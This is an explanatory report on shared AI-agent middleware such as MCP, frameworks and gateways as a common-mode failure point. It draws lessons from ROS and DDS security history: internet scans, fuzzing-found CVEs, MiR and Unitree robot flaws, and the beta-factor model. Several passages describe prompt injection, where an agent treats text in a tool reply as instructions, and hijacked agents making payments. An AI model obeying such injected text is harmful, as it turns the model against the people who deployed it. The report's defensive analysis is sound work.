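# Shared agent middleware as a common-mode failure point: lessons from the security history of ROS

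## What agent middleware is and what common-mode failure means

Agent middleware is the shared software between an AI model and the things the model acts on. A language model on its own only produces text, so an AI agent relies on other programs to run the model in a loop. These programs give the model a task, carry out the actions it writes down, and return the results so it can choose the next action. Developers usually install these programs rather than write them from scratch. They use a protocol for calling tools, a library that runs the loop (an orchestration framework, such as LangChain or Microsoft Agent Framework), and often a gateway that forwards requests to one of several model providers. Two unrelated companies can therefore depend on the same code, and on the same maintainers to fix it.

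The most prominent tool-calling protocol is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created in late 2024 and later contributed to the Linux Foundation. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of 30 agent products, lists 12 of its 13 enterprise agents as supporting MCP.

Robot builders came to depend on shared middleware before agent builders did. The Robot Operating System (ROS) is open-source software that the parts of a robot use to exchange messages. It began with no built-in security, and its designers later rebuilt it as ROS 2 on top of an industrial messaging standard that had some security features. This history makes ROS the closest precedent for agent middleware.

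### One request, step by step

Suppose an accounts clerk asks a company's agent whether the company has paid a certain invoice.

The application first sends the model the clerk's question and a list of available tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a schema for its inputs. The model replies with a structured proposal to call the invoice look-up tool with a specific invoice number. Nothing has happened yet in the accounting system. At this step, unrelated deployments share the model and perhaps the gateway in front of it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists "model monoculture" as a separate risk factor because agents that run on the same model have the same blind spots.

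Next, the orchestration framework reads the proposal and decides whether to go ahead. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP) architecture, the application in this role is the host, which holds the full conversation, handles the user's consent and enforces security policy. MCP's rules for tools recommend that a human always be able to refuse a call, but they leave the form of that check to the developer. Agents built on the same framework therefore share its default settings, including whether a human is asked to approve a call.

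The host then passes the call to a client, a small component that talks to exactly one server. The client wraps the call in a message and sends it. Since the July 2026 revision, each message is self-contained and has the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can route or block the call without opening the body. The shared parts are the specification, the gateway and the development kits that programmers use to build clients and servers. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project counted close to half a billion downloads a month across its main kits. That figure overstates the number of deployments, since automated builds download the same package repeatedly, but it gives a sense of how much software depends on a few repositories.

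A server receives the call and runs the tool. It may be a process on the clerk's own machine or a service on the web. The specification requires the server to validate its inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitize its outputs. Many companies may run the same server package, or rent space for different packages from the same host.

Finally, the tool needs a credential to query the accounting database. This might be the clerk's own login, a service account that the whole company uses, or a key that the server's operator holds on behalf of all its customers. Deployments share authority at this point, and even flawless code does not make that safer. The database checks the credential but cannot determine whether the clerk wanted the query.

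The tool's reply travels back along the same path, and the model reads it before choosing its next action. The reply may contain text from a stranger, such as a note that a supplier typed into an invoice, and the model, unlike most older software, may mistake that text for an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The specification recommends that clients validate replies before passing them to the model, but a valid reply is hard to define when it is free text.

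MCP's designers intended that servers not be able to read the whole conversation or see into each other, and they made the host responsible for keeping them apart. A flaw in one server package should therefore affect only what that server can access, while a flaw in the host's framework could affect everything the host connects to.

### The same path through a robot

A warehouse robot that has to stop for people might run three programs, which ROS users call nodes. One node reads the laser scanner and publishes distances on a named channel, called a topic. A planning node subscribes to that topic, works out a path and publishes speed commands on a second topic. A controller node subscribes to those commands and drives the motors. ROS 2 also has services, for requests that need a reply, and actions, for long tasks that report progress. An agent's tool call resembles a service more than a topic.

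Publishing on a topic is anonymous and many-to-many. A developer can watch any topic by subscribing to it, with no change to the rest of the robot (Macenski, Foote and colleagues, 2022, *Robot Operating System 2*). This is very convenient for debugging, but without access control, anyone else who gets onto the network can watch topics just as easily.

ROS 1 relied on a central name server and its own transport. For ROS 2, the designers wanted an existing standard and chose the Data Distribution Service (DDS), partly because it came with a security specification. Cabral Berenfus (2021), in *Security vulnerabilities on the Data Distribution Service (DDS)*, counted more than ten implementations of the standard, used in robots, air traffic management, space systems and healthcare devices. A report of 13 flaws, one of them in the standard itself, prompted the article.

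A robot developer rarely touches DDS directly. The developer's code calls a client library, the client libraries are built on a common C library, and an adapter layer beneath that allows one vendor's middleware to replace another's. ROS 2's *About Different Middleware Vendors* justifies maintaining several adapters on the ground that the project should not depend on any single implementation. *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zenoh, a newer protocol that is not a form of DDS, joined the top tier of support in 2025. ROS 2's *Release Lyrical Luth* lists four top-tier options for the 2026 version. ROS 2 uses Fast DDS unless a team selects another option.

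The security features are similarly available but off by default. *ROS 2 DDS-Security integration* (Fazzari, 2019) describes how DDS can give each process a private key, a certificate that proves its identity and a signed file of permissions. The tools that set this up are called SROS2.

The two stacks line up roughly as follows.

| Layer | AI agent | ROS 2 robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chooses the next action | Language model | Planning node |
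| Library under the developer's own code | Orchestration framework | ROS client library |
| Common standard | MCP | DDS |
| Software that implements the standard | MCP development kits and gateways | Fast DDS, Cyclone DDS, Connext and others |
| Acts on the world | Tool behind a server | Controller node |
| Grants authority | Token, key or service account | Certificate and permissions file, if security is on |

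Robots that run on language models combine the systems in both columns, so for them the comparison is more than an analogy. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) groups ROS, DDS, cloud models and remote programming interfaces into one category of attack surface, "middleware, network, and external services", and reports that researchers have studied it little compared with cameras and action commands.

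The parallel is imperfect in two ways. First, ROS messages have declared types. A speed command is a set of numbers, so the controller cannot interpret it as a new task, but a tool's reply to an agent is often prose, which a model can mistake for one. Second, DDS traffic mostly stays on a local network, so an attacker usually has to get into that network first, whereas MCP servers have been moving from the user's own machine to the public web.

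### Common-mode failure and the beta factor

A common-mode failure occurs when several systems fail from one shared cause. Engineers also speak of common-cause failure, which the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, defines as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". The idea matters most where people rely on redundancy. Two pumps are much safer than one if they break for unrelated reasons, but hardly safer if both draw power from the same cable.

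The standard way to put a number on this is Fleming's beta factor. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes it as still the default model in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers the safety of electronic control systems. Suppose a component fails in a given year with probability p. The model assigns a fraction β of that probability to a cause that strikes every copy at once. The remaining 1 − β strikes each copy independently. A redundant pair then fails together with probability of about

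βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If each copy fails with probability p = 0.01 and a fraction β = 0.1 of failures have a shared cause, the chance that a shared cause makes both copies fail is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001. Each copy also has a 0.009 chance of failing by itself, and the chance that both do so is 0.009², or 0.000081. The total is about 0.00108, compared with 0.01², or 0.0001, if all failures were independent. The pair is therefore about eleven times as likely to fail together, and over nine-tenths of that risk comes from the shared term, βp. Adding a third copy would only lower the chance of total failure to about 0.00100, because extra copies don't reduce βp.

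The result is sensitive to β even when β is small:

| β | Pair fails together, per year | Compared with independence | Whole fleet fails together, per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0001 | 1 × | practically never |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 2 × | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.00108 | 11 × | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.00503 | 50 × | 1 in 200 |

The last column concerns a fleet, meaning all the deployed systems that rely on the same component, whoever owns them. For a fleet of 1,000 systems, with p = 0.01 and β = 0.1 as before, the expected number of failures is 10 a year, the same as under independence. But in 999 years out of 1,000 about nine systems fail, and in the remaining year all 1,000 do. The standard deviation is about 31, compared with about 3 under independence. Someone who watched the fleet for ten years would have a 99% chance of never seeing the shared event, and might reasonably but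 wrongly conclude that failures were independent.

A change can also lower the expected number of failures while raising the chance of the worst case. If the owners all switched to one better-maintained component, p might fall to 0.004 while β rose to 0.5. They would then expect four failures a year instead of ten, but the chance of losing everything at once in a given year would double to 1 in 500. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse a thousand simultaneous failures are than a thousand scattered ones. They might be much worse for a hospital network or a payment system.

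These values of p and β are illustrative. Nobody appears to have measured β for shared agent middleware, and the closest work concerns the language models themselves. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies a beta-factor split to three redundant language-model agents whose answers go to a majority vote. It notes that the voting component sets a floor on the system's failure rate, because if that component fails, the number of agents behind it makes no difference. A gateway that every agent must pass through would have the same effect. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies the beta-factor model to AI systems that review other AI systems built from the same parts. It cites a finding that nine language-model judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44 between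 their errors. This finding does not give a value of β for outages or break-ins in the software around the models.

The model also has limits that matter for security. It assumes that a shared event takes down every system, which real ones seldom do. More refined versions, such as the binomial failure rate model, let a shock hit each system only with some probability; at 0.3, a shared event would take down about 300 of the thousand. A more serious problem is that the model takes p as given. Unlike metal fatigue, attackers target popular components, because a flaw in a library with a thousand users is worth more to them than a flaw in one with ten. But popularity also brings more reviewers and quicker repairs, so it could raise or lower p.

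### Four routes to correlated failure

An inherited flaw is a weakness that products acquire from a shared component they are built on. It may go unnoticed for years, but when it is published, all those products become vulnerable at once. An attacker still has to reach and exploit each system, so the damage depends on how many systems are reachable and how quickly their owners install the fix. The flaw may be in one implementation or in the standard itself. If it is in the standard, switching vendors does not help.

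A poisoned release works faster. An attacker publishes a malicious version of a trusted package through the package's own channel, and users' update systems deliver it, so the attacker does not need to find the victims. Users who update in the hours or days before someone notices receive the malicious code, while those who have pinned their software to an older version do not. Updating promptly therefore increases the risk from a poisoned release, although it reduces the risk from an inherited flaw.

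Agents that rely on a shared service can all fail when it goes down, even if none of their own software has a flaw. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried to contact 179 remote MCP servers from two public registries, and 76 accepted a connection. Of those, 65 (about 85%) sat behind the network of a single company, Cloudflare. The servers scored 0.736 on the index that competition authorities use for market concentration, where anything above 0.25 counts as high. However, the sample is small, and the measurements date from June 2025. One registry, Smithery, supplied 150 of the 179 addresses, and all 56 of its reachable servers used Smithery's own domain. If those all sat behind Cloudflare, as the common domain suggests, then only about nine of the other 20 did. That is still a large share to lose in a single outage, but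 it is well below the 85% for all reachable servers.

The fourth route is a credential valid across the fleet. Anyone who steals it can enter every system that accepts it until someone revokes it, even if the software is updated. In a ROS 2 system with security enabled, each process trusts certificates signed by a designated authority. If an operator uses one authority for all its robots, that authority's signing key can create a valid identity for any of them. For agents, the equivalent is the server operator's master key, or a gateway that stores every customer's tokens. The July 2026 revision of MCP ties each client's credentials to the authorization server that issued them, which reduces the number of places where a stolen credential works.

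### Failure, hijack and three different counts

Any of these routes may lead to failure, where the system stops or gives useless results, or to hijack, where an outsider gains control of what it does. Outages usually cause failure, while poisoned releases and stolen credentials more often lead to hijack. Inherited flaws can cause either.

Redundancy protects against failure because the second agent can take over when the first one stops. It doesn't protect against hijacking in the same way, because a healthy second agent does not reverse a payment that the hijacked one has made. If either agent can do the harm alone, the risk is the chance that at least one of them is hijacked. For the pair above, that is about 0.019 a year, nearly twice the risk with a single agent. Hijacks may also go unnoticed for longer than failures, since a hijacked agent can keep doing its ordinary work.

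Reports about security incidents often confuse three counts: exposed, vulnerable and compromised systems. A system is exposed if an outsider can reach it, vulnerable if it is also open to a known flaw, and compromised only if someone has actually broken in. Each count is normally smaller than the one before, sometimes by orders of magnitude, so a headline that swaps one for another can mislead badly. In Sohail's survey, the 76 servers that accepted a connection were exposed. Of these, 63 required authentication before they would list their tools, six failed at a later stage of the connection, and seven listed their tools to anyone. A scanner for hidden malicious instructions passed all seven. The survey found no vulnerable server among the few it could scan, but it could not check the 63 that required authentication, and it did not look for break-ins.

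### The question and three answers

AI agents increasingly use the same few components to reach their tools, their data and each other. Can one flaw or poisoned release in these components disable or hijack many agents at once? Do the lessons that ROS developers learned about authentication, permissions and disclosure apply here?

One view is that shared middleware is a common-mode failure point, and that its βp grows with every new deployment that adopts the same package. A second view is that one well-maintained component is safer than many obscure ones, since each alternative has its own flaws, and experiments with independently written programs suggest that even separate teams tend to make some of the same mistakes. A third view is that the danger lies in the model that many agents share and in the access their owners grant them, so an agent with broad credentials that is vulnerable to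 prompt injection would be about as dangerous on any middleware.

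## The security record of ROS and ROS 2

Willow Garage, a robotics incubator, introduced ROS in 2007, and it became a common platform for research robots. DeMarinis, Tellex and colleagues (2018) explain in *Scanning the Internet for ROS* that the designers deliberately left out security because they had no clear model of who might attack a robot and were not security experts.

In ROS 1, a central program called the master keeps a list of the robot's nodes and the topics they publish. A node that needs laser readings gets the publishing node's address from the master and then connects to that node directly. The master accepts any program that contacts it, without a password or certificate, and nodes do not encrypt their messages by default. If a robot runs ROS without a firewall, "anyone can connect to your robot", as a researcher explained in an account of the scan by Brown University (2018).

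This was a reasonable design for a robot on a closed lab network. The Open Source Robotics Foundation regarded a virtual private network (VPN), which admits only approved machines, as the best way to secure a ROS system. Every PR2, an early research robot, shipped with a VPN configured. But ROS did not check whether its network was closed. An add-on called SROS later provided encryption, certificates and limits on what each node could do. In 2018 its website still described it as "highly experimental", and Macenski and colleagues describe it as successful but difficult to maintain.

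### The 2018 scan

Stefanie Tellex and George Konidaris, roboticists at Brown University, asked colleagues in network security to help them find out how many ROS robots an outsider could reach over the internet. Between December 2017 and January 2018, the team scanned the public IPv4 address space, about 3.7 billion addresses, three times. They spread each scan over seven weekdays to avoid burdening networks.

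In each scan, the team first looked for machines that accepted connections on the port that a ROS master normally uses, then discarded any that seemed to accept connections on every port. Next, it sent the remaining machines an ordinary web request, to which a ROS master replies with a recognizable error. It sent ROS queries only to machines that passed these checks, and used them only to read the names of topics, services and parameters, the ROS version and, where there was one, a description of the robot's body. The team did not subscribe to any topic or send any robot a command without its owner's permission.

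The scans found 144, 122 and 102 ROS masters, across 28 countries. More than 70% were on university or research institution networks. DeMarinis and colleagues also found two of their own robots, which they had not meant to leave on the public internet.

Most of these masters were not running a robot. The team counted a host as a robot only if its topic names suggested both a sensor and something that moves, with no sign of a simulator. Only 19 hosts passed this test in the first scan, 13 in the second and 12 in the third. The other 125 hosts in the first scan included 37 simulators, 37 masters with nothing attached and 24 hosts with sensors only.

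The Brown team tested what an outsider could do with two robots. One was their own Baxter, a two-armed research robot. They had opened a path through their router for a remote experiment and forgotten to close it, which left Baxter reachable for several months. From outside, they could change its control settings and send it arm positions, but the router stopped them from viewing its camera feed. The other was Herb2, at the University of Washington, whose operators had put it online for an important demonstration. With the operators' consent, the team watched its camera feed at about 1.5 images a second, made it speak and moved its neck. Moving the neck required an unpublished file, which the Washington lab sent them. The lab told them that out-of-range commands could have damaged the neck.

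So an open master did not always give an outsider full control. Baxter's router and Herb2's unusual hardware each blocked part of the access. Neither was intended as a defense, though, and the team noted that many robots use standard names and message types that need no private file.

The scans may have missed some exposed robots and misclassified others. The team searched only the default port, and many hosts were online for only a few hours or days, so a single scan would miss some of them. The team also read only the names of topics, so they could not confirm that a camera or an arm was there. They matched 41 hosts across all three scans and 48 across two, which implies roughly 240 different machines over the whole period. All of these were exposed, and nearly all were probably vulnerable because ROS 1 requires no credentials, but the scans did not measure how many had been compromised.

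### The same scan six years later

In *Understanding the Internet-Wide Vulnerability Landscape for ROS-based Robotic Vehicles*, Chen, Der and colleagues repeated the earlier scans between September and November 2023 with almost the same method. Their three scans found 202, 196 and 185 ROS 1 hosts, an average of 194, compared with 123 in the earlier scans. In total, they found 381 different hosts, 240 of which appeared in only one scan.

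Cleaning robots accounted for most of the increase. The 2018 study found none, while the new scans found 56, 65 and 50. Without them, the totals would have been 146, 131 and 135, only slightly above the old figures. The share of hosts on research networks fell from about 70% to about 35%. Chen and colleagues also counted seven to nine likely physical drones and eight to 13 likely autonomous vehicles in each scan.

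The cleaning robots matter more to common-mode failure than their number alone would indicate. In 2018 the typical exposed host was a one-off research set-up that a lab had carelessly connected through its own mistake. But most of the cleaning robots belonged to a single group with nearly identical nodes and sensors, which suggests that they ran much the same software. Their owners probably never knew that they were running ROS. If a manufacturer ships a product with an open master, every unit has the same weakness, and only the home router protects it from the internet.

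Chen and colleagues did not scan for ROS 2, so nobody should read their figures as a measure of how the redesign worked out.

### Why ROS 2 adopted DDS

In June 2014, before the project had decided whether to use DDS, Woodall, one of ROS 2's designers, made the case for it in *ROS on DDS* (Woodall, 2014). The alternatives were to improve the ROS 1 transport or to build a new one from existing libraries. His first argument was that DDS would leave the project with much less code to maintain. DDS also had a written specification that outsiders could review, audit and implement, whereas ROS had only a reference implementation and a few basic descriptions on a wiki. Because DDS programs find each other directly, a robot would no longer depend on a central master. Warships, dams, financial systems and spacecraft already used DDS, which suggested that it was reliable.

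Woodall also had reservations. DDS was complex, and ROS would have to work within a design that others had made for other purposes. The DDS community was also very different from that of ROS. When users of one leading product asked questions online, the vendor's employees almost always answered, and Woodall saw no large group of volunteers to rely on.

Macenski and colleagues report that when the project compared DDS with messaging systems such as ZeroMQ and RabbitMQ, its security specification also counted in its favor.

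The move to DDS removed a single point of failure from each robot, but it gave all ROS 2 robots a shared specification and default implementation. Developers could change vendors, but Woodall did not intend them to do so often. The project would recommend one implementation and support it best. Teams that keep the default therefore all run the same DDS code.

### Testing six implementations

Researchers had already found weaknesses in the DDS standard. In 2015 one group argued that the first version of the DDS security specification did not stop unauthorized nodes from reading or inserting data. In 2019 another group showed that the next version still revealed identifying details about each node to anyone listening.

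The broadest test came in 2021, when a team from the security firms Trend Micro, TXOne Networks and Alias Robotics worked with ADLINK, the company behind Cyclone DDS. *A Security Analysis of the Data Distribution Service (DDS) Protocol*, by Maggi, Vosseler and colleagues, examined six implementations, three of them open source. The team read the specification and wrote a tool to parse and create DDS messages. They then looked in each product for the code that parses external data, because attackers can reach errors there most easily.

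They tested that code mainly by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and watching for crashes. Their fuzzers tracked which parts of the code each input reached and used that information to choose the next inputs. When they could not see a product's source code, they fuzzed the compiled program. They also randomly altered configuration files to check whether the products would read them safely. They found the flaw in the specification almost by accident, while building the message tool.

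The work led to 13 entries in the CVE catalogue, the public list of known software flaws. Four describe the same weakness in the specification, recorded separately for four products. The other nine describe programming errors, each recorded for a single product.

| Implementation | Specification flaw | Errors in network code | Errors in reading configuration files | Total CVEs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
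| Connext DDS | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| OpenDDS | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Cyclone DDS | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GurumDDS | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Fast DDS | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| CoreDX DDS | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All six | 4 | 5 | 4 | 13 |

*Cybersecurity in the ROS 2 communication middleware*, a post about the project on the ROS community forum, reports that the specification flaw affected every DDS implementation, including those with a zero in the first column because they have no CVE for it. The totals also don't show which products are safer. Fast DDS has only one entry, but the same post mentions serious flaws and pitfalls in Fast DDS that the researchers did not find elsewhere.

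#### The flaw in the specification

DDS nodes find each other by exchanging discovery messages, and the standard requires a node to answer without first checking that the sender is genuine. An outsider can exploit this to make a node send unwanted traffic to a third machine, which is called reflection. When the node sends more data than it received, this is called amplification. Maggi and colleagues measured amplification of between 2 and 33 times. That is far less than the worst known case on the internet, which exceeds 10,000 times, but robots also tend to have less spare network capacity. Switching on DDS's optional security features does not remove the flaw, because they don't protect discovery messages.

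A vendor cannot fully fix this alone, because a product that did not respond to unknown senders would break the standard and might no longer work with other vendors' products. That compatibility is much of what customers pay for. The vendors therefore limited how much traffic a node sends, but a complete fix has to wait for a change in the specification.

#### The nine programming errors

Five of the nine errors were in code that handles messages from the network. Depending on the product, a malformed message could crash a node or exhaust its memory, and in some cases might let an attacker run code on the machine. The other four involved configuration files. To exploit those, an attacker would have to get a malicious file onto a developer's or integrator's computer, which is harder but could affect everything the developer later ships.

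No CVE for a programming error in the table covers more than one product, so a robot maker who switched vendors would have escaped that particular bug. But the errors were often of the same kind. For example, Connext DDS and Cyclone DDS both mishandled configuration files, and the open-source products interpreted network messages in very similar ways. Outside the table's 13 entries, one implementation read configuration files with a library that nobody had maintained since 2010. Its weakness came from a dependency, much as a robot's might come from DDS.

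Maggi and colleagues mark all 13 flaws as affecting ROS 2. This is true in that ROS 2 can run on any of these products, but a robot normally runs on one at a time. When the researchers published their results, ROS 2's two most recent defaults had been Fast DDS, in the Foxy release, and Cyclone DDS, in the Galactic release. Neither had any of the five programming errors in network code, which were the worst errors, so these affected only teams that had chosen another vendor. A team that had kept the default would have inherited the specification flaw and perhaps the two configuration-file errors in Cyclone DDS.

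#### From a software flaw to a robot

The researchers also tested how a crash would affect a moving robot. When they used two of the OpenDDS flaws on a simulated robot, the node that depended on the middleware stopped abruptly. The laser sensor kept measuring, but its readings no longer arrived in time for the robot to detect obstacles and stop. They got the same result on a real TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, using a flaw in Connext DDS and stuffed toys as obstacles.

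In these tests, the robot lost its sight, but no one took control of it. The tests are also relevant to the severity of the Connext flaw. CISA's *Multiple Data Distribution Service (DDS) Implementations (Update A)* (2021), an advisory from the US government's cybersecurity agency, scores the flaw at 6.6 out of 10 and says an attacker needs local access to exploit it. Maggi and colleagues scored it at 8.6, and their experiment crashed the robot over the network.

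Maggi and colleagues also found that one DDS developer had left its build system open to the internet with the default login still in place. Anyone who found it could have altered the source code, and customers would then have received a compromised release through the normal channel. The developer never replied to the researchers' warnings, but somebody secured the system a few months later. The researchers describe no tampering.

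### Public DDS services

DDS belongs on private networks, but when the same team spent a month sending discovery messages across the IPv4 internet, 643 hosts in 34 countries responded. China had 333, Finland 118 and the United States 47. About 45% of the hosts were at universities and research centers. About two-thirds (426) ran Fast DDS, which the scan identified by its older name.

The researchers found at least 68 hosts running outdated versions. The true number may be much higher, because Fast DDS did not expose its version, so the team could not assess the 426 hosts running it. They did not scan more deeply because an unexpected message might disturb a machine that controls something physical. An outdated version is not always vulnerable, but the team confirmed that some of the hosts were vulnerable to the flaws they had just reported.

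DDS also runs in telecoms equipment, data centers and power systems, and the replies did not generally show what a host was for, so the 643 hosts cannot all be assumed to be ROS 2 robots. Several replies came from the network of a Swedish internet provider, which the researchers believe used DDS to manage its customers' broadband equipment. Almost 63% of the hosts revealed at least one private network address, which could help an intruder map the network behind them. Tens of hosts also kept sending traffic long after receiving one small message, which showed that the specification flaw affected systems outside the laboratory.

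### MiR and the robots built on it

The Danish company Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR) makes wheeled robots that carry loads around factories, warehouses and hospitals. In June 2020 the Spanish security firm Alias Robotics published 14 flaws in them. According to *CVE-2020-10272* (2020), the US National Vulnerability Database's entry for one of these flaws, MiR's robots used the default ROS packages, which gave access to the robots' nodes and topics without authentication. An attacker on a robot's wired or wireless network could therefore take control of the robot.

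The companion entry, NVD's *CVE-2020-10271*, records that the robots offered this access on all their network connections. It calls this "the result of a bad set up" and notes that a proper configuration of ROS could mitigate it. Responsibility was therefore divided between ROS, which relied on the network to keep strangers out, and MiR, which shipped robots whose network did not. Customers who bought the robots to move pallets had no reason to know about either decision.

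CISA's *Mobile Industrial Robots Vehicles and MiR Fleet Software* lists ten flaws. Two were in the Linux kernel and had CVE numbers from 2017, and two involved open access to ROS. Others came from MiR's own choices, such as a default password on the safety controller that could have let an attacker on the robot's internal network disable the emergency stop. The advisory covers five robot models and MiR Fleet, the company's software for managing them.

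The weakness also affected products that other companies had built on MiR's robots. In *PT-2020-12021*, the security firm Positive Technologies (2020) lists ten products affected by the authentication flaw. Five are MiR's own models, and the others are the ER200, ER-Lite, ER-Flex, ER-One and the machines of UVD Robots. Alias Robotics (2020) drew particular attention to a robot that was disinfecting hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic. The products built on MiR's robots inherited the flaw from ROS through the MiR base, and a repair has to pass through the same levels.

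The exact number of robots affected seems to be unknown. Alias Robotics put MiR's sales at more than 10,000 robots, while Idaho State University's *Vulnerabilities Leave Automated Mobile Robots Susceptible to Attack* gives more than 5,000, in over 60 countries. Alias Robotics also had a commercial interest, since its own account, *The week of Mobile Industrial Robots' bugs*, promotes a security product for the same robots. Both figures count MiR robots made or sold. An attacker would still have needed access to each site's network, and neither source gives the number of sites where an outsider could have gained it.

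### Unitree's humanoid robots

The Chinese company Unitree sells the G1, a humanoid robot, and a separate version called the G1 EDU. On August 27, 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published two flaws in the G1 EDU, CVE-2026-76639 and CVE-2026-76640. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that either flaw could give an attacker complete control of the computer that moves the robot. The first requires access to a nearby network, and an attack using the second starts within Bluetooth range.

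The Bluetooth attack originally depended on a mistake in Unitree's cloud service, which the robots shared. When someone requested a robot's key, the service checked that they had a valid account but not that the account owned the robot, so any customer could obtain the key to someone else's machine. This was close to having a credential that works across a whole fleet, because one missing check on a central server weakened the protection of every robot that relied on it. Unitree corrected the check in July 2026, which was easier than repairing a flaw in the robots because owners did not need to install anything. However, anyone who already had a robot's key could still use it.

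Laflamme also tested whether an attack could spread from one robot to another, using two G1 robots in one room. The test showed that an attack could spread between two nearby machines, but not that it could cross a city, or even a warehouse with different network settings. Laflamme reports that the cloud fix breaks that particular demonstration. At the time of The Hacker News report, nobody had confirmed which firmware version, if any, repaired the two flaws in the robots themselves, or whether other Unitree models had them.

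The report does not connect either G1 flaw with ROS or DDS. The flaws are evidence about shared software in robots more generally, and weaker evidence about what ROS developers got wrong. Another Unitree entry from 2026, CVE-2026-27509, involves unauthenticated DDS and is more similar to the MiR case.

### Attacks in the wild

None of these scans, advisories or product cases documents a mass hijack of ROS robots by a real attacker. In the demonstrations, researchers took control of their own machines, or of Herb2 with its operators' consent. DeMarinis and colleagues reported that they knew "anecdotally" of compromised robots. Their example was the Baxter model, which had known security weaknesses, but they said they knew of no specific Baxter that someone had broken into.

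Two studies looked for attackers directly. While scanning in 2017 and 2018, the Brown team ran one machine that recorded every attempt to connect to the usual ROS 1 port. It recorded only the team's own scan, a result the team called "far from conclusive", since one machine can easily be overlooked. In November and December 2023, Chen and colleagues ran 38 honeypots, decoy systems that record whoever contacts them, on cloud servers around the world. The honeypots received more than 4,000 packets from over 220 addresses. Some were probably hostile, including an attempt to exploit Log4Shell, a well-known flaw in other software. But no message to the ROS 1 ports used the protocol that an attacker would need to control a robot. The ROS 2 ports received genuine DDS discovery messages. Most came from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and one came from a Danish university.

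This is evidence that indiscriminate attacks on public ROS hosts were rare in late 2023, though it covers only a few weeks. The decoys ran a textbook demonstration in which one node sends a short text to another, so an attacker looking for a real robot might have lost interest. They also could not have detected an attack inside a factory or hospital network, where a MiR robot would have been vulnerable.

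In 2021 CISA knew of no public exploits that specifically targeted the 13 DDS flaws. However, CISA warned in its advisory on MiR robots that public exploits were available, so a lack of tools would not explain an absence of attacks on those robots.

The small number of easy targets may explain the lack of a known mass hijack better than the robots' security does. An attacker who took over every host in an average 2023 scan would have gained only 194 machines of many different kinds, about 31 of them simulations.

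## The case that shared middleware is a common-mode failure point

Attackers had little to gain from the few ROS robots on the public internet, but the worry about agent middleware is that a very large number of systems run the same code. Security researchers made this argument about Microsoft Windows long before language-model agents existed.

### The monoculture argument

In 2002 Windows accounted for 94% of the consumer operating systems sold in the United States. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that this exposed society to the same danger a farmer faces by planting only one crop. Its main examples were NIMDA and Slammer, worms (programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next). They spread quickly because they "did not have to guess much about the target computers", nearly all of which had the same weaknesses.

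Spare computers would not have helped, so Geer and colleagues distinguished redundancy, which protects only against random faults, from diversity, which limits how far an attack can spread. Only diversity reduces the beta factor, β. Publishing a patch was not enough either. The patch for Slammer had been out for six months when the worm struck, but many ordinary users did not know how to install patches, and operators of critical systems were afraid to install them without long testing.

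Geer and colleagues also imply an economic argument. Suppose an attacker must spend $50,000 to find a usable flaw in a component and gains $100 from each system that runs it. The attack pays only if more than 500 systems share the component. If 1,000 systems share it, the attacker profits by $50,000. If their owners spread them evenly over ten components, a flaw in any one is worth only $10,000, so the attacker has no reason to look for it.

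With these invented numbers, diversity both removes the motive for an attack and limits the damage. But if a flaw costs only $5,000 to find, all ten components are worth attacking, and diversity only limits each loss to 100 systems. AI is likely to lower that cost. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos and promoted it as a tool for finding flaws in other organizations' software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*.

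Geer and colleagues wanted governments to ensure that no operating system ran on more than half the computers in a critical industry. They also wanted open standards, so that different products could work together. MCP is an open standard with official development kits in ten programming languages, but a weakness in a standard can spread to every product that follows it, as happened with the DDS specification.

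The computer industry association that published the 2003 report had campaigned against Microsoft's dominance during the antitrust case, but it said the authors had reached their conclusions independently. Geer lost his job at a security consultancy after the report came out. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reported that he felt vindicated because Microsoft planned to scramble the code in Windows Vista so that copies would differ. Scrambling helps against attacks that depend on where a program keeps things in memory, but not against attacks that exploit something every copy does by design.

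### How much agents share

The 2025 AI Agent Index found support for MCP in 12 of 13 enterprise products. By that measure, the protocol is about as common among business agents as Windows was on home computers. Unlike copies of Windows, however, products that support MCP don't necessarily contain the same code.

Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that monthly downloads of the official kits had quadrupled during the year. According to the Model Context Protocol project, the Python and TypeScript kits have each passed one billion total downloads. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft all endorsed the July 2026 revision, and Microsoft described MCP as "foundational" to Foundry, its platform for building agents. Manufact, a much smaller company, reported hosting thousands of MCP servers.

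Changes to the protocol also reach the kits quickly. All four of the best-supported kits could use the July revision by the end of its first day (Kale, 2026, *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*). A mistake in the specification could therefore enter all the main kits at once, though it would reach applications only when their developers upgrade.

Many applications inherit a kit indirectly. GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent, uses LangChain's adapter for MCP, as ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* explains, and the adapter uses the official MCP code. Someone who installs GPT Researcher may not know that it includes either one. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post about research by the security company OX Security, reports that more than 32,000 code repositories depend on MCP packages. That count may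 include abandoned experiments as well as finished products.

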